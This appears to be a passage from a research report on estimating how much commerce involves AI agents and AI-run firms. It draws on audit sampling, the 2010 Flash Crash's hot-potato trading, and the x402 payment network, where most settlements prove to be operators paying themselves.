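The last row assumes that the missing data resemble the observed data. Manski warns that this assumption is common but rarely credible outside ideal experiments. Businesses that pay by invoice may differ greatly from people who pay by card. If 80% of invoice sales were automated, the firm's true share would be 52–61%, far outside that row's range.

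The weaker assumption in the second row resembles Manski and Molinari's assumption that untested people were no more likely to be infected than tested people, since doctors mostly tested those with symptoms. This narrowed the range for Illinois's infection rate to 0.1–51.7%. The assumption is less convincing for the manufacturer because, although people may negotiate many of the large contracts, supermarkets' reordering systems also pay by invoice.

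The observer also cannot use an average from the wider economy. *Visa targets more agentic commerce amid thin transactions* (Hobart-Williams, 2026) reports that in July 2026 Mastercard cited research estimating that agents mediate 0.4% of global e-commerce transactions by number and 0.2% by value. The share for a firm that sells data to software could be far above those averages, while a hairdresser's could be zero.

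### Sampling the invoices

The better solution is for an auditor with access to the manufacturer's books to sample its invoices and ask each customer whether a person chose the purchase. Payment records alone would not be enough. Visa expects automatic invoice payments to be among the first business uses of AI agents to catch on, but software that pays a bill may have had no part in choosing the goods.

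Invoices vary in size, so the auditor should give larger ones a greater chance of selection. The Australian standard, AUASB's *ASA 530 Audit Sampling*, describes a method that treats each dollar as a separate item. The auditor picks dollars at random and examines the invoices that contain them, which makes a $100,000 invoice 100 times as likely to be selected as a $1,000 one. The fraction of selected invoices that are automated estimates the share by value.

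Suppose 60 of 200 selections, or 30%, are automated. The 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.3 × 0.7 / 200) = 6.4 percentage points,

so the automated share of invoices is about 24–36%. This narrows the range for the whole firm from 4–73% to about 18–35%.

A larger sample would help less. Sampling error in the invoices accounts for 7.6 of the remaining 17 points, and checking 800 invoices would halve it. The other 9.1 points come from uncertainty about cards and stablecoins, which checking more invoices would not reduce.

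Certainty would require checking many more invoices. The auditor would have to start with the largest and work down until the rest no longer mattered. AUASB gives an example in which 20% of items make up 90% of the value. If the manufacturer's 10,000 invoices followed that pattern, checking the largest 2,000 would still leave 10 points of uncertainty about the invoice channel, compared with 13 points at 95% confidence for the random sample of 200.

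*Risk-limiting Financial Audits via Weighted Sampling without Replacement* (Shekhar, Xu and colleagues, 2023) presents a way to reduce the number of checks. The method estimates the fraction of a firm's money that its records misstate. The automated-counterparty share is the same calculation, with "automated" in place of "misstated". The auditor checks one transaction at a time and stops once the range around the estimate is narrow enough. The ordinary margin of error above would be unreliable with this approach because it assumes a sample size fixed in advance.

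The method can also use a program's guess about each transaction, based, for example, on how regularly a customer's orders arrive. Good guesses reduce the number of checks needed. If the guesses are useless, the method adjusts to give them no weight, so the auditor does not have to trust the program.

Some customers won't answer. If 40 of the 200 refused and 48 of the other 160 were automated, the share among those who replied would still be 30%. But the 40 who refused could all be automated or all be human, so the share among all 200 could be anywhere from 24% to 44%. When a customer doesn't confirm a debt, AUASB suggests that auditors look at later cash receipts instead. Receipts would show that the customer paid, but not who or what decided to buy.

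The result would also include every automated counterparty, even simple reordering scripts. To estimate trade with AI-run firms, the auditor would have to ask who runs each customer's business. If 12 of the 200 invoices went to AI-run firms, and any number of the automated card and stablecoin customers might be AI-run too, those firms' share of the manufacturer's sales would be between 2% and 19%.

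### Who could make the estimate

The range depends heavily on what data the observer can access. The table assumes that the manufacturer publishes its total revenue and that the public knows its stablecoin addresses.

| Observer | What the observer can use | Range for the manufacturer |
|---|---|---|
| Member of the public | Published revenue and the payment ledger | 0.5–96% |
| Customer with 8% of sales, all automated | Its own purchases | 8–100% |
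| Card network that handles all the card sales | Card tags | 4–77% |
| Tax authority | Invoices, without customers' answers | 0–100% |
| Tax authority that can question customers | The sample of 200 invoices | 14–62% |
| Auditor | The sample, card tags and the ledger | 18–35% |

A member of the public learns almost nothing, because the ledger covers only a tenth of the firm's sales. A large customer knows how it makes its own purchases, but would need the same information from many other customers. The card network may not receive the signals about agents, and it has commercial reasons to keep its figures private. Hobart-Williams reports that Visa did not disclose how many of its 281 billion transactions in the past year came from agents.

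Some countries require firms to send their invoices to the tax authority electronically. Those invoices identify the buyer, the seller and the amount, but a tax authority has little reason to ask whether software placed the order. Its main advantage over an auditor who sees only one firm's books is that it may have records for thousands of firms. If it also knew which of them were AI-run, it could check whether those firms traded with each other more than their size would predict.

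Observers could also cooperate. If the card network and the tax authority compared only their final ranges, 4–77% and 14–62%, the combined range would still be 14–62%. If they shared their estimates for each channel, it would be about 18–39%, almost as narrow as the auditor's. Privacy law might prevent this, though they could share the channel totals without naming customers.

The auditor has the best access, but the firm usually hires the auditor to check its accounts, not to find out who makes its customers' decisions. Someone would have to require or pay for the extra work. The manufacturer may not know who makes those decisions either. PYMNTS Intelligence surveyed 1,185 merchants and found that only 23% could clearly identify AI-driven traffic and purchases.

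### How a firm could change its measured share

A firm that wanted to look less automated could put people between itself and its AI-run customers. Suppose the manufacturer sends $7.5 million of its automated invoice sales, or 15% of its revenue, through a wholesaler whose two employees place every order by hand. The wholesaler resells to the same AI-run customers. The automated share of invoices would fall from 30% to 5%, and the estimate of the firm's share from another sample of 200 would be about 5–18%. If the wholesaler kept 2% of the sales, this would cost the manufacturer only $150,000 a year. The manufacturer could hide purchases from AI-run suppliers in the same way.

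Each sampled customer would truthfully report that a person had placed the order, so a larger sample would not expose the arrangement. The auditor would have to find out who the wholesaler's customers were and whether its employees ever refused an order. If the wholesaler did not cooperate, the auditor could treat those sales as unknown. The range would then be about 5–33%, which is less precise but removes the benefit of the disguise.

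Moving sales to untagged channels is even easier. Suppose half of the manufacturer's tagged card customers switch to agents that don't use the tag. The tagged share falls from 12% to 6%, and an observer who still assumes the tag catches at least half of automated purchases would estimate 6–12%, even if the true share remained 20%. Edwards and colleagues point out that the correction needs error rates that also hold for the group under study. A firm that wants to avoid detection can make its own error rates differ from the ones the observer assumes.

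Detecting agents by their behaviour would make them harder to hide, since it does not depend on a tag. However, Wang and colleagues warn that future agents may behave more like people. Firms that hide their agents would have the strongest reason to use agents of this kind.

Other firms might want a higher share, perhaps to persuade investors that many AI agents are buying their product. If the manufacturer had 10,000 sales and 2,000 were automated, it could have its own agents make another 30,000 purchases at one cent each. Its share by number would rise from 20% to 80% for $300, most of which it would pay to itself. The share by value would barely change. To raise the share by value from 26% to 38%, the manufacturer would need about $10 million in extra automated sales, perhaps by trading back and forth with a friendly firm. Sales on that scale would appear in its accounts, where an auditor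 might question them.

### Privacy and trade secrets

A list of customers and order sizes can reveal the customers' plans. If a food company suddenly bought a million small cartons from the manufacturer, a competitor who saw the list might guess that the food company was about to launch a product. Card and ledger records can also expose personal purchases once someone links an account to a name.

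Value-weighted sampling tends to select the customer relationships that firms most want to protect. In 200 selections, a customer with 10% of the manufacturer's invoice value would be selected about 20 times, while one with 0.01% would have only a 2% chance of being selected at all. The auditor would have to ask the selected customers how they make decisions, which an AI-run firm may consider a trade secret. Good guesses from a program could reduce the number of customers the auditor has to question.

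The auditor could keep the details confidential and publish only the firm's range, but outsiders would then have to trust the auditor's judgment about what counts as a person choosing a purchase. They would also lose the breakdown by product, which they need to tell a trading cluster from ordinary demand for a specialized good. But if the manufacturer made one kind of carton for only two customers, publishing the figures for that carton would let each work out how much the other had bought.

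## The Flash Crash of 2010, when trading programs traded with each other

On May 6, 2010, futures on the S&P 500, an index of large US companies' shares, fell about 6% in less than 14 minutes and regained almost all of the loss in the next 23. Near the lowest price, a small group of trading programs rapidly bought and sold contracts among themselves. This trading probably made the fall worse, but the same programs had traded in much the same way over the previous three days, when the market was calm.

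### How the crash unfolded

At 2:32 p.m. New York time, a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to hedge shares it owned. The E-mini was the most heavily traded future on the index. The company used a program set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. These details come from a joint report by the CFTC and the Securities and Exchange Commission, which *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes at length. For a similar sale earlier, the company had combined manual trading with programs that took account of price and time, and the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours to sell.

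The early buyers included high-frequency traders, whose programs trade very often but hold little. A 2014 draft by Kirilenko and colleagues reports that these programs bought about 3,000 contracts in the first ten minutes. The programs then began to sell, competing with the mutual fund's program for the remaining buyers.

The most intense trading came between 2:45:13 and 2:45:27. According to the joint report's figures, quoted in FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, high-frequency traders traded over 27,000 contracts in those 14 seconds, about 49% of total volume, while adding only about 200 to their holdings. The price fell about 1.7%.

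One second later, the exchange's computers paused trading for five seconds. By then the mutual fund's program had sold about 35,000 contracts, and buy orders remained for fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the number that morning. Prices steadied after the pause and were nearly back to their earlier level by 3:08.

In a 2011 draft, Kirilenko and colleagues suggest that the programs traded with each other because their usual trading partners were unable or unwilling to submit orders, which left mostly other high-frequency traders to deal with.

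### The net-to-gross ratio

The regulators called this "hot potato" trading. One way to measure it is to divide the change in a group's holdings by the amount it traded:

R = |ΔH| / G

Here ΔH is the change in the group's combined holdings and G is the number of contracts it traded. For the 14 seconds, R is 200/27,000, or about 0.7%. Themis Trading, a brokerage critical of high-frequency trading, quotes Gary Gensler, then the CFTC's chairman, comparing the trading to a table tennis rally, which can go on for a long time before anyone wins the point. In this comparison, the point is a purchase by someone who will hold the contract overnight.

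A low ratio doesn't prove that a group's members are trading with each other. Suppose a group of programs buys 5,050 contracts and sells 4,950, so that R is 1%. The programs could be ordinary middlemen, making all of these trades with outsiders. Or they could trade 4,900 contracts among themselves, buy 150 from outsiders and sell 50 to them. R is the same in both cases, and telling them apart would require records that identify both parties to each trade.

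The regulators had such records, but the published figures don't show how many of the 27,000 contracts went from one high-frequency trader to another. These traders normally accounted for about 34% of volume, so if traders were matched at random, about 34% of their trading would have been with each other. When their share of volume rose to 49%, the expected figure would have risen to 49% as well. The programs therefore may not have formed a trading cluster in the strict sense. They could have traded with each other more often simply because other traders had left.

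The ratio also depends on the period measured. High-frequency traders usually end the day with almost no contracts, so their ratio for a whole day is close to zero even when nothing is wrong. It is more useful when measured over seconds or minutes.

### Why the selling program sold faster

The 9% limit was supposed to keep the mutual fund's order from moving the price much. According to a statement quoted by Benefits Canada, a pensions magazine, traders normally treat high volume as a sign that a market can absorb large orders. On May 6 much of the volume came from contracts changing hands repeatedly, so it overstated how many people wanted to buy and keep them.

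On the three previous days, an average of about 5,900 contracts were traded each minute. At that pace, the 9% rule would have let the program sell about 530 contracts a minute, and the whole order would have taken about two hours and 20 minutes. During the fall, the program sold about 2,600 a minute. This was partly because there was more genuine trading that day, but each contract that the high-frequency traders passed around also raised the limit.

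The program's own sales could raise it too. Let U be the volume per minute unrelated to the program, and suppose that each contract it sells leads to k contracts of trading in total as others pass it on. If the program sells S contracts in one minute, in the next it sells

0.09 × (U + kS).

With U at 6,000, sales settle at about 590 contracts a minute if nobody passes the contracts on (k = 1), about 980 if k is 5, and 5,400 if k is 10. If k is above about 11, sales never settle, because each contract sold creates enough volume to justify selling more than one contract in the next minute.

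This model is simplified because U and k would change as prices fell. The 2014 draft puts the increase in trading during the crash at about 14 times the size of the mutual fund's order, but that ratio isn't an estimate of k, because many other investors were also selling heavily.

Kirilenko and colleagues mention another explanation of the crash, from a study by Menkveld and Yueshen, which argues that the usual link between the E-mini and a fund that tracks the same index may have broken down. Nanex, a market data company, disputed part of the official account, arguing that the mutual fund's program never submitted orders that would trade immediately. But Menkveld and Yueshen found that half of the program's sell orders were market orders, which trade immediately.

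### What the account records show

Kirilenko and colleagues used records of every E-mini trade during the main trading hours of May 3–6, including the accounts on both sides. More than 15,000 accounts traded. The exchange's tag for automated orders was not yet compulsory, so the researchers identified high-frequency traders by their behaviour. They chose the 16 accounts that traded most often among those that bought and sold throughout the day while keeping their holdings very small compared with their volume.

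The researchers chose these accounts using only data from the three days before the crash, so an account that piled up contracts on May 6 would have stayed in the group, and they could check whether its behaviour had changed.

| | May 3–5, daily average | May 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts traded in the whole market | 2.4 million | 5.1 million |
| Gap between the day's highest and lowest price | 1.5% | 9.8% |
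| High-frequency traders' share of volume | 34.2% | 28.6% |
| Contracts traded by high-frequency traders | about 820,000 | about 1,460,000 |
| Limit of their combined holdings | about 4,000 contracts | about 4,000 contracts |

The programs' share of trading volume fell on the day of the crash, so that measure alone would have given no warning. Neither would their holdings. According to the 2014 draft, a reader could not have picked out May 6 from charts of these holdings with the dates and prices removed.

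The researchers also tested how the programs responded to price changes from second to second. On the calm days, high-frequency traders bought about 32 more contracts in a second when the price rose by one tick, the smallest possible move, than in a second when it didn't change. They found no significant change in this pattern while prices were crashing, but slower middlemen, whom they call Market Makers, did respond differently to price changes during that time.

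The fall lasted only about 800 seconds, so this test could have missed a moderate change. Given the published margin of error, the programs' response during the fall could have been from about 19 to 47 contracts per tick. That range rules out a complete reversal but not a noticeably weaker or stronger response.

The strongest evidence that trading during the crash was unusual is the net-to-gross ratio, which compares the change in the programs' holdings with their trading volume over short intervals. Both drafts use this comparison and find far more hot-potato trading during the crash than on the three calm days before it. Machines routinely traded with each other in high volume, so the unusual part was how little their holdings changed relative to that volume. Three days are too few to show how often the ratio falls this low without a crash. The ratio was also most extreme in the last seconds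 of the fall, which would have left almost no time to act on it.

The study's 2011 and 2014 drafts conclude that high-frequency traders did not trigger the crash but made it worse, while the published version emphasizes how little their trading changed. Both findings can be true, because a program can follow the same strategy every day and do harm only when selling is unusually heavy. Shortly before the pause, high-frequency traders aggressively sold about 2,000 contracts they had bought earlier, and the price dropped further. On a calm day, the market could probably have absorbed those sales easily.

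The high-frequency traders were also too small to have stopped the fall without drastically changing their strategy. During the fall, investors who were building up short positions sold about 34,000 more contracts than long-term buyers bought, which was more than eight times the most the high-frequency traders ever held. Other traders bought most of the difference, and some of them were probably selling the underlying shares at the same time.

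### The rule that stopped the fall

The exchange had a rule called Stop Logic, which paused trading if the next trade would move the price by more than six index points. At 2:45:28, the next trade would have moved it by 6.5. For five seconds, traders could enter, change or cancel orders but could not trade. The exchange then held an auction, as it did at the start of every trading day, to set a new price. The first trade was at 1,056.75, just above the low of 1,056, and the price began rising rapidly about five seconds later.

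The timing suggests that the pause helped by giving buyers a moment to decide what they would pay, but falling prices might have attracted those buyers anyway.

Trading stopped automatically at 2:45:28. People at the exchange had chosen the threshold and the length of the pause in advance, and the rule applied to every program without anyone needing to know what each one was for. In this sense, people kept control of the market without choosing individual trades. The programs also remained open to outside influence, as the price recovered when other investors returned.

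This kind of control depended on every E-mini trade passing through one exchange. Shares trade on several exchanges, and many kept falling after the futures had begun to recover. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 shares and funds took place at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 levels. The 2014 draft recommends wider use of short pauses but acknowledges that competing exchanges would struggle to coordinate them.

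A pause rule would be even harder to apply to AI-run firms that deal with each other by private contract, because no common system handles all their trades. Drift might not trigger a pause anyway, since an AI-run food company could slowly change what it makes over five years without ever causing a sudden price move.

The crash is not good evidence of drift at the trading firms. The 2011 draft estimates that high-frequency traders made money consistently on the calm days and even more on May 6, so their owners probably got what they wanted. The mutual fund's program also followed its instructions, which told it to ignore the price. The damage came from how these programs interacted, and it mostly hurt other people. A group of automated firms can therefore harm outsiders even while each firm's owners remain in charge.

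### Whether fast trading makes markets cheaper

The main argument for high-frequency trading is that it lowers costs for everyone else. A pension fund that wants to sell 200 contracts at 11:00 may not find another investor to buy them at that moment. If several programs compete to buy the contracts and resell them a few seconds later, the fund can sell immediately and at a better price. If this argument is right, most of the trade between machines is part of a service to investors, which fits the efficient-automation reading.

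The most recent evidence here is the study described earlier, in which CFTC economists judged high-frequency trading good for the market on balance. They attributed the benefit to programs that offer to buy and sell. One of their examples of harmful trading is programs rushing to reduce their holdings, as happened just before the pause in 2010.

The 2014 draft explains how aggressive trading can cost slower investors money. Suppose buy orders for 100 contracts remain at a price of 1,000, and heavy selling is about to fill them. Fast programs sell 100 contracts to those buyers, then offer to buy at 999.75. If the selling continues, they buy the contracts back at that price and make $1,250. The slower buyers have paid more than they would have a moment later. In the published study, high-frequency traders accounted for about 34% of aggressive buying overall but 58% in the last 100 contracts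 before a price rise, which fits this account.

Average costs also barely reflect rare crashes. The Flash Crash lasted 36 minutes, less than 0.04% of a year's daytime trading, and the CFTC study begins after it. Suppose fast trading saves an investor one tick, or $12.50, on each of 100 contracts a month, which adds up to $15,000 a year. Selling 100 contracts at the bottom of the crash instead of just before it began would have cost that investor about $359,000, or 24 years of savings. Few investors would be that unlucky, but those who were would gain little from lower average costs.

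The 2014 draft argues for short trading pauses rather than a tax on high-frequency trading, because the programs' owners would pass at least some of the tax on to other investors. A pause rule like the E-mini's costs investors almost nothing on an ordinary day, since it takes effect only when the price is about to jump.

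## The network of x402 payments

Regulators could reconstruct the Flash Crash because their records identified the accounts on both sides of every trade. The public ledger gives anyone a similar record of x402 payments. In July 2026, Ling and colleagues used it to map who paid whom on the Base network over 280 days. Their map covers 136.7 million settlements (completed payments recorded on a ledger) worth $44.1 million.

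About 85% of the settlements were between accounts that seem to belong to the same operator. The network consists mostly of separate stars, each with one recipient at the centre and its payers around it. If AI agents were buying from and selling to each other, one would expect far more links between the stars.

### From accounts to operators

Ling and colleagues identified the buyer in each payment from the signed authorization. An analyst could easily mistake the facilitator's account, which submits the payment to the ledger, for the buyer's, and would then count only 129 buyers in the whole period. To recognize facilitators, the researchers compared two lists that different groups maintain. The lists agreed on 29 of 30 facilitators, and the remaining facilitator handled only about 0.01% of settlements.

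The researchers then looked for accounts with the same operator. They linked accounts funded by the same source, often in identical amounts, and batches of accounts whose addresses had matching endings. They never linked accounts through exchanges or other widely shared services, because that could have grouped strangers. They counted a funder only if nearly all the accounts it funded belonged to one group.

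This grouping makes the network look much more concentrated. The 112 busiest paying accounts make up half of all settlements, but it takes only three operators to reach the same share.

Facilitators' accounts can be just as misleading. Nine of them each submitted between 3.24% and 3.26% of settlements, shares so similar that one company was probably spreading its traffic across all nine. Bitquery similarly found in later data that 20 accounts submitted nine in ten payments on Base, and that a single wallet had funded them all in matching instalments.

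### Testing whether money leaves the group

The study's main test is for value closure, the condition in which money paid inside a group never reaches anyone outside it. The researchers traced the money that funded each account, the x402 payments it made, and what the recipient did with the money afterwards. If a group's receiving account, or hub, takes in I dollars and passes E dollars on to outsiders, one can measure closure as

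C = 1 − E/I,

which is 1 when nothing leaves.

Ling and colleagues class a settlement as fictitious if an account paid itself, or if both accounts belong to the same group and no money left that group. A settlement is internal if both accounts belong to the same group but some money left it. The rest are unattributed, because the researchers found no link between payer and recipient.

| Class | Share of settlements | Value | Share of value | Average payment |
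|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fictitious | 21.20% | $23.9 million | 54.08% | 82 cents |
| Internal to a linked group | 63.78% | $7.4 million | 16.82% | 9 cents |
| Unattributed | 15.02% | $12.8 million | 29.09% | 63 cents |

Most of the fictitious payments came from three wallets that paid themselves in November 2025. They did so 27.1 million times in about 15 days, or roughly 21 times a second, and all stopped within two seconds of each other. *Opening Bell* (2026), a newsletter from the digital-asset company Copper, attributes 44% of a $52 million total for Base and Solana, or about $23 million, to the same episode. This is close to the amount the study's figures imply.

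A wallet that pays itself keeps the same balance, so it can use the same dollar for any number of payments. The three wallets' payments averaged roughly 80 cents, so the wallets could have recorded their $23 million while holding very little money. The share by value is usually harder to inflate than the share by number, but payments to oneself inflate both.

The other fictitious payments came from four closed groups. Their hubs sent on $779,489 in total, none of it to outsiders. The largest hub returned its entire $422,064 to the account that had funded the group.

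"Fictitious" may be too strong a word for these four groups. A company could take card payments from real customers and use transfers between its own wallets to record what they bought. Ling and colleagues allow for this possibility in the internal class, and it seems to apply here too. Even if it does, the totals would barely change, because the four groups made only about 1% of all settlements.

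### One operator's money

The hub of an operator called lnpay received 31.6 million payments, 23% of all settlements. The money went in a circle:

1. A funding account put in $10,000.
2. It gave 337 wallets identical sums of $40 or $50.
3. The wallets made 31,551,433 payments to the hub, worth $415,765 in total, or about 1.3 cents each. They paid no seller outside the group.
4. The hub sent $408,848 back to the funding account.

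So C is 0.983. Filling all 337 wallets once would have taken at least $13,480, which suggests the operator was already reusing returned money. If the operator's only capital was $10,000, each dollar went through the hub about 42 times.

The remaining $6,917 left the group, so Ling and colleagues class lnpay's payments as internal rather than fictitious. They make no claim about the operator's intentions or its business off the ledger. lnpay advertises a payment service on its website, and some of these payments may correspond to customer activity there.

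The study also divides each group's settlements by the number that reached outsiders. In a group linked to the operator t54, about 273,000 of 29.5 million settlements reached outsiders, a ratio of 108. For another operator, ainalyst, the ratio was about 7,800.

The evidence for these groups goes beyond shared funding. In t54's group, 70% of the payers made their first payment on the same day. In ainalyst's group, money came back 16 seconds after funding a payer. These two groups and lnpay together account for 51% of all settlements. Even if every group linked only by funding consisted of independent parties, 72% of settlements would still be fictitious or internal.

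An analyst who looked for trading clusters without checking ownership would find a very strong one here. Almost all the payments to lnpay's hub came from its own group, although the group made only about 23% of all payments. The size-corrected measure from the start of the report, (q − p)/(1 − p), would therefore be close to its maximum of 1.

### Between $188,000 and $20.3 million

Ling and colleagues could not say how much of the $44.1 million was trade between independent parties, so they gave a range. The lower figure, $187,861 or about $670 a day, is the unattributed money that reached a service in Coinbase's public catalogue. The upper figure, $20,258,746, includes all payments that were not fictitious. Excluding internal payments as well would reduce it to $12.8 million.

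The range is wide partly because the ledger does not record the server's reply, so a one-cent payment looks the same whether the buyer received a forecast, an error message or nothing. Many recipients also appear in no catalogue and could be private services or ordinary wallets.

The grouping can be wrong in both directions. An operator could fund each wallet separately through an exchange, and payments between those wallets would look independent. A platform that holds money for thousands of real customers might pay from wallets it had funded itself, and the customers' purchases would look internal. More months of the same records would not fix either problem.

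The catalogue is also a poor guide to who is selling. Its 25,163 listings on Base directed payment to 811 accounts, of which 624 had ever received any money and 249 had received at least $10. Two accounts were the payees for 77% of the listings, and together they had received only about $2,234.

The researchers tried to classify the unattributed payers by their behaviour. Seven people reviewed 500 payers and reached a clear majority on 438. They judged 280 of these to be manufactured, meaning that an operator was generating the payments itself. Models trained on those judgments flagged 88% of the 457,400 unattributed payers as manufactured.

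This result needs great caution, and the study leaves it out of its main figures. The reviewers may have treated regular, tiny payments as a sign of fakery even though real AI agents also make them. In tests, the models flagged about 84% of the payers that reviewers had called manufactured. If that rate held for the unattributed payers, the models would flag only about 84% of them even if all were manufactured. They flagged 88%, so their error rates probably differ in this group, and the correction formula used earlier would put the manufactured share above 100%, which is impossible.

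New records might narrow the range. Coinbase has added support for codes that record which app offered the service, which facilitator settled the payment and which client program started it. If the codes were widely used, it would be easier to match payments to services. But a code for a client program doesn't identify its owner. Coinbase also presents the codes as a way to track rewards, which could give operators another reason to make payments to themselves.

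Copper is more optimistic than these figures might suggest. It describes a genuine layer of metered services, including Virtuals Protocol and BlockRun, that has no self-payments and grew steadily during 2026. Copper estimates this machine-to-machine economy at "a few million dollars", well within the study's range.

### A network of stars

To study the network's shape, Ling and colleagues drew a link from one account to another whenever the first had paid the second over x402. The resulting network had about 537,000 accounts and 719,000 links, or 1.3 links per account. Astuti and Piras (2026), in *Italian Business-to-Business Invoicing Data*, mapped electronic invoices between 1.6 million Italian firms in 2019 and found 36 links per firm. They cite averages for other countries ranging from 8 in Estonia to 39 in Ecuador.

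The comparison is rough because invoices cover nearly everything a firm buys and one firm may use many x402 accounts. Still, the x402 network is extremely thin. Its 20 largest stars contain 93% of all settlements.

Reciprocity measures how often payments go both ways. Garlaschelli and Loffredo, in *Patterns of link reciprocity in directed networks*, define it as

ρ = (r − a)/(1 − a),

where r is the fraction of links with a return link and a is the fraction of all possible links that exist. Subtracting a removes the return links that would arise by chance, much as the correction for size removes trade that random mixing would produce. The result is 1 if every link has a return link and 0 if return links are no more common than chance.

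For x402 payments, ρ is 0.025. Garlaschelli and Loffredo report 0.68–0.95 for trade between countries, 0.52 for links between web pages and about 0.2 for e-mail. Trade between countries is a very high standard for comparison because a whole country sells thousands of products, while single firms often have no reason to buy from their customers. A mill that sells flour to a bakery, for example, may never buy bread from it.

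Bipartivity is a better test of whether sellers trade with other sellers. A network is bipartite if its members can be split into two groups, such as buyers and sellers, with every link running between the groups. A single triangle prevents this, as when a weather company pays a satellite company, which pays a computing company, which pays the weather company. The x402 network scores 0.9642 out of 1, so it divides almost cleanly into accounts that pay and accounts that receive.

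*Functional structure in production networks* (Mattsson, Takes and colleagues, 2021) applied a related measure to trade between companies in the Dutch province of Zeeland, reconstructed from national statistics. The score was far below 1. Most companies both buy and sell, so ordinary trade does not divide them neatly into buyers and sellers.

Chains of trade are also nearly absent. A strongly connected core is a group in which a chain of payments leads from any member to any other. *Corporate payments networks and credit risk rating* (2017) found that the largest such core in a network of company payments contained about 20% of the firms and more than half of the links. In the x402 network, the core is almost empty, and 20% of settlements went to accounts that never made an x402 payment.

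The network has one dense area. If one repeatedly deletes every account with fewer than 58 partners, 94 accounts remain, each linked to at least 58 of the other 93. None of the busiest operators' hubs is among them. Even a hub with 10,000 customers can drop out if those customers have no other partners, because they are deleted first. The 94 accounts are the nearest thing in the data to a market in which members trade with each other, but they could also be one operator's wallets.

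Finally, the hubs share hardly any payers. The study measures the overlap between two hubs by dividing the number of payers they share by the number that paid at least one of them. Among the 40 largest hubs, the average overlap was 0.0036, and most pairs shared no payers. In ordinary industries, competitors often share customers. Mattsson and colleagues cite research on Japanese companies in which large rivals rarely traded directly but had many suppliers and customers in common. An AI agent choosing freely between weather services would probably try several over a few months, so those services would have a payer in common.

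### Why the shape is weak evidence of fakery

Ling and colleagues warn that an honest billing network can have the same shape. Households pay an electricity company every month, the company doesn't buy anything from them, and few households pay two electricity companies at once. Each company would be the centre of a star on a ledger. A popular service that charges software per request would look much the same.

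Firms' use of separate accounts for sales and purchases also makes stars more likely. The weather company might receive payments in one account and buy satellite data from another. The map would then show two unrelated accounts, one that only sells and one that only buys. This would lower reciprocity, raise bipartivity and break up chains of trade, even if the company traded actively in a real market. The map of Italian invoices doesn't have this problem because each point on it is a firm.

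The map of x402 links also leaves out ordinary transfers. lnpay's hub sent money back to its funder without using x402, so the map shows a circular flow of money as one-way. A cluster can therefore be almost completely closed and still have a reciprocity close to zero. Testing for closure requires records of all transfers, including those made outside x402.

Evidence from Solana, another network that carries x402 payments, is mixed. Ling and colleagues counted 49.5 million settlements there and found that one recipient took 65% of them. More than 95% of payers sent at least nine in ten of their payments to a single recipient. Bitquery looked at one day in August 2026, after the study ended, and found no seller with more than 5.4% of payments. But Bitquery counted all payments of a cent or less in which someone else had covered the network fee, and it acknowledges that these include spam.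 Payments may have become less concentrated since the study, or the lower figure may only reflect Bitquery's broader definition.

On Base, the later data are closer to the study's findings. The busy wallet on Base and the one-cent payments on Polygon made up 83% of the payments that Bitquery attributed to agents. The rest came to about 2.2 million payments a month across four networks. About 1,300 sellers on Base received at least ten payments in July, and roughly three-quarters of them were still being paid in August. Some of these may be real businesses with regular customers.

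### Payments that never sleep

The timing of payments provides evidence that doesn't depend on who funded whom. For each payer with at least 50 settlements, the researchers fitted a smooth 24-hour wave to its activity and divided the wave's height by the average rate. A payer that is equally active at all hours scores 0. A score of 0.79 means the wave peaks at 79% above the average and falls to 79% below it.

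| | Payers in the fictitious class | Payers in linked groups | Customers of listed services |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median day–night score | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.79 |
| Active on only one day | 2.1% | 2.1% | 6.1% |
| Median time from first to last payment | 220 days | 48 days | 16 days |

The last column shows customers the study could not link to an operator. A randomly chosen customer from this group would have a higher score than a randomly chosen payer from the fictitious class 85% of the time. However, the score measures only how concentrated a payer's activity is, so a script that ran for one hour and never again would score close to 2, the maximum, without having any daily rhythm.

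Manufactured accounts also tend to last longer than those of real customers, who often try a service and leave. An operator's wallets keep paying for as long as the operator runs them. This is a problem for methods that treat persistence as a sign of a real buyer. For example, the strict test in Hodge's estimate counted only payers that had been active for months, though its earlier screens would have removed many manufactured accounts.

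A day–night rhythm in payments is evidence that people are involved, but the lack of one is not evidence that the payments are fake. An agent that answers questions for office workers would be busiest during office hours, while an AI-run warehouse might buy traffic data from an AI-run mapping company every minute of the night. Timing alone would not distinguish a truly decoupled group of AI-run firms from an operator paying itself.

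### What happened when payments stopped being free

Inflating a count of x402 payments was very cheap in 2025 because the facilitator covered the network fee and the operator got its money back. Ling and colleagues estimate that facilitators would have paid about $356,000 in fees for all 136.7 million settlements, or $143,000 by another method. Operators could also benefit from high counts, because the tracking website x402scan ranks services by completed payments and some projects cite heavy traffic to promote their digital tokens.

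Coinbase, which handled 64% of the settlements, began charging on January 1, 2026. The first 1,000 payments each month remained free, and each one after that cost a tenth of a cent. These fees would have added about $31,500 to the cost of lnpay's 31.6 million payments, far more than the $6,917 that left its group.

On the day the fee began, daily settlements fell by about 684,000. Monthly settlements fell from 43 million in December to about 12 million in January, and active payers dropped from 46,791 to 14,581. It was the largest lasting fall in the period.

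This would be expected if many payments had been made only because they were free. But the study could not separate the effect of the fee from that of the shutdown of several operators' wallets in the same month. Honest sellers would also have noticed the fee, since a tenth of a cent is 10% of the price of a one-cent forecast. The fee can't have ended the largest campaign, because the three self-paying wallets had stopped more than a month earlier, three days before Coinbase announced the charge.

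The pattern of growth before the fee is more persuasive evidence. From October to December, the number of active payers fell from 175,234 to 46,791, while average monthly settlements per payer rose from 23 to 920. If ordinary customers had been adopting x402, the number of payers should have risen. Nearly all the biggest changes in the daily total came from an operator starting or stopping a campaign. One exception was a jump in October, when people used x402 payments to create a new digital token.

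### A third explanation for a closed cluster

Decoupling and efficient automation are both explanations that require the members of a trading cluster to be different firms. In the x402 data, a cluster may simply be one operator paying itself to raise the number of payments. Such a cluster can be fully automated and almost completely closed, and can trade far more with itself than its size predicts. It may have nothing for sale, and therefore no human buyer to influence it. But the operator can still control it completely, so the cluster is not evidence of drift.

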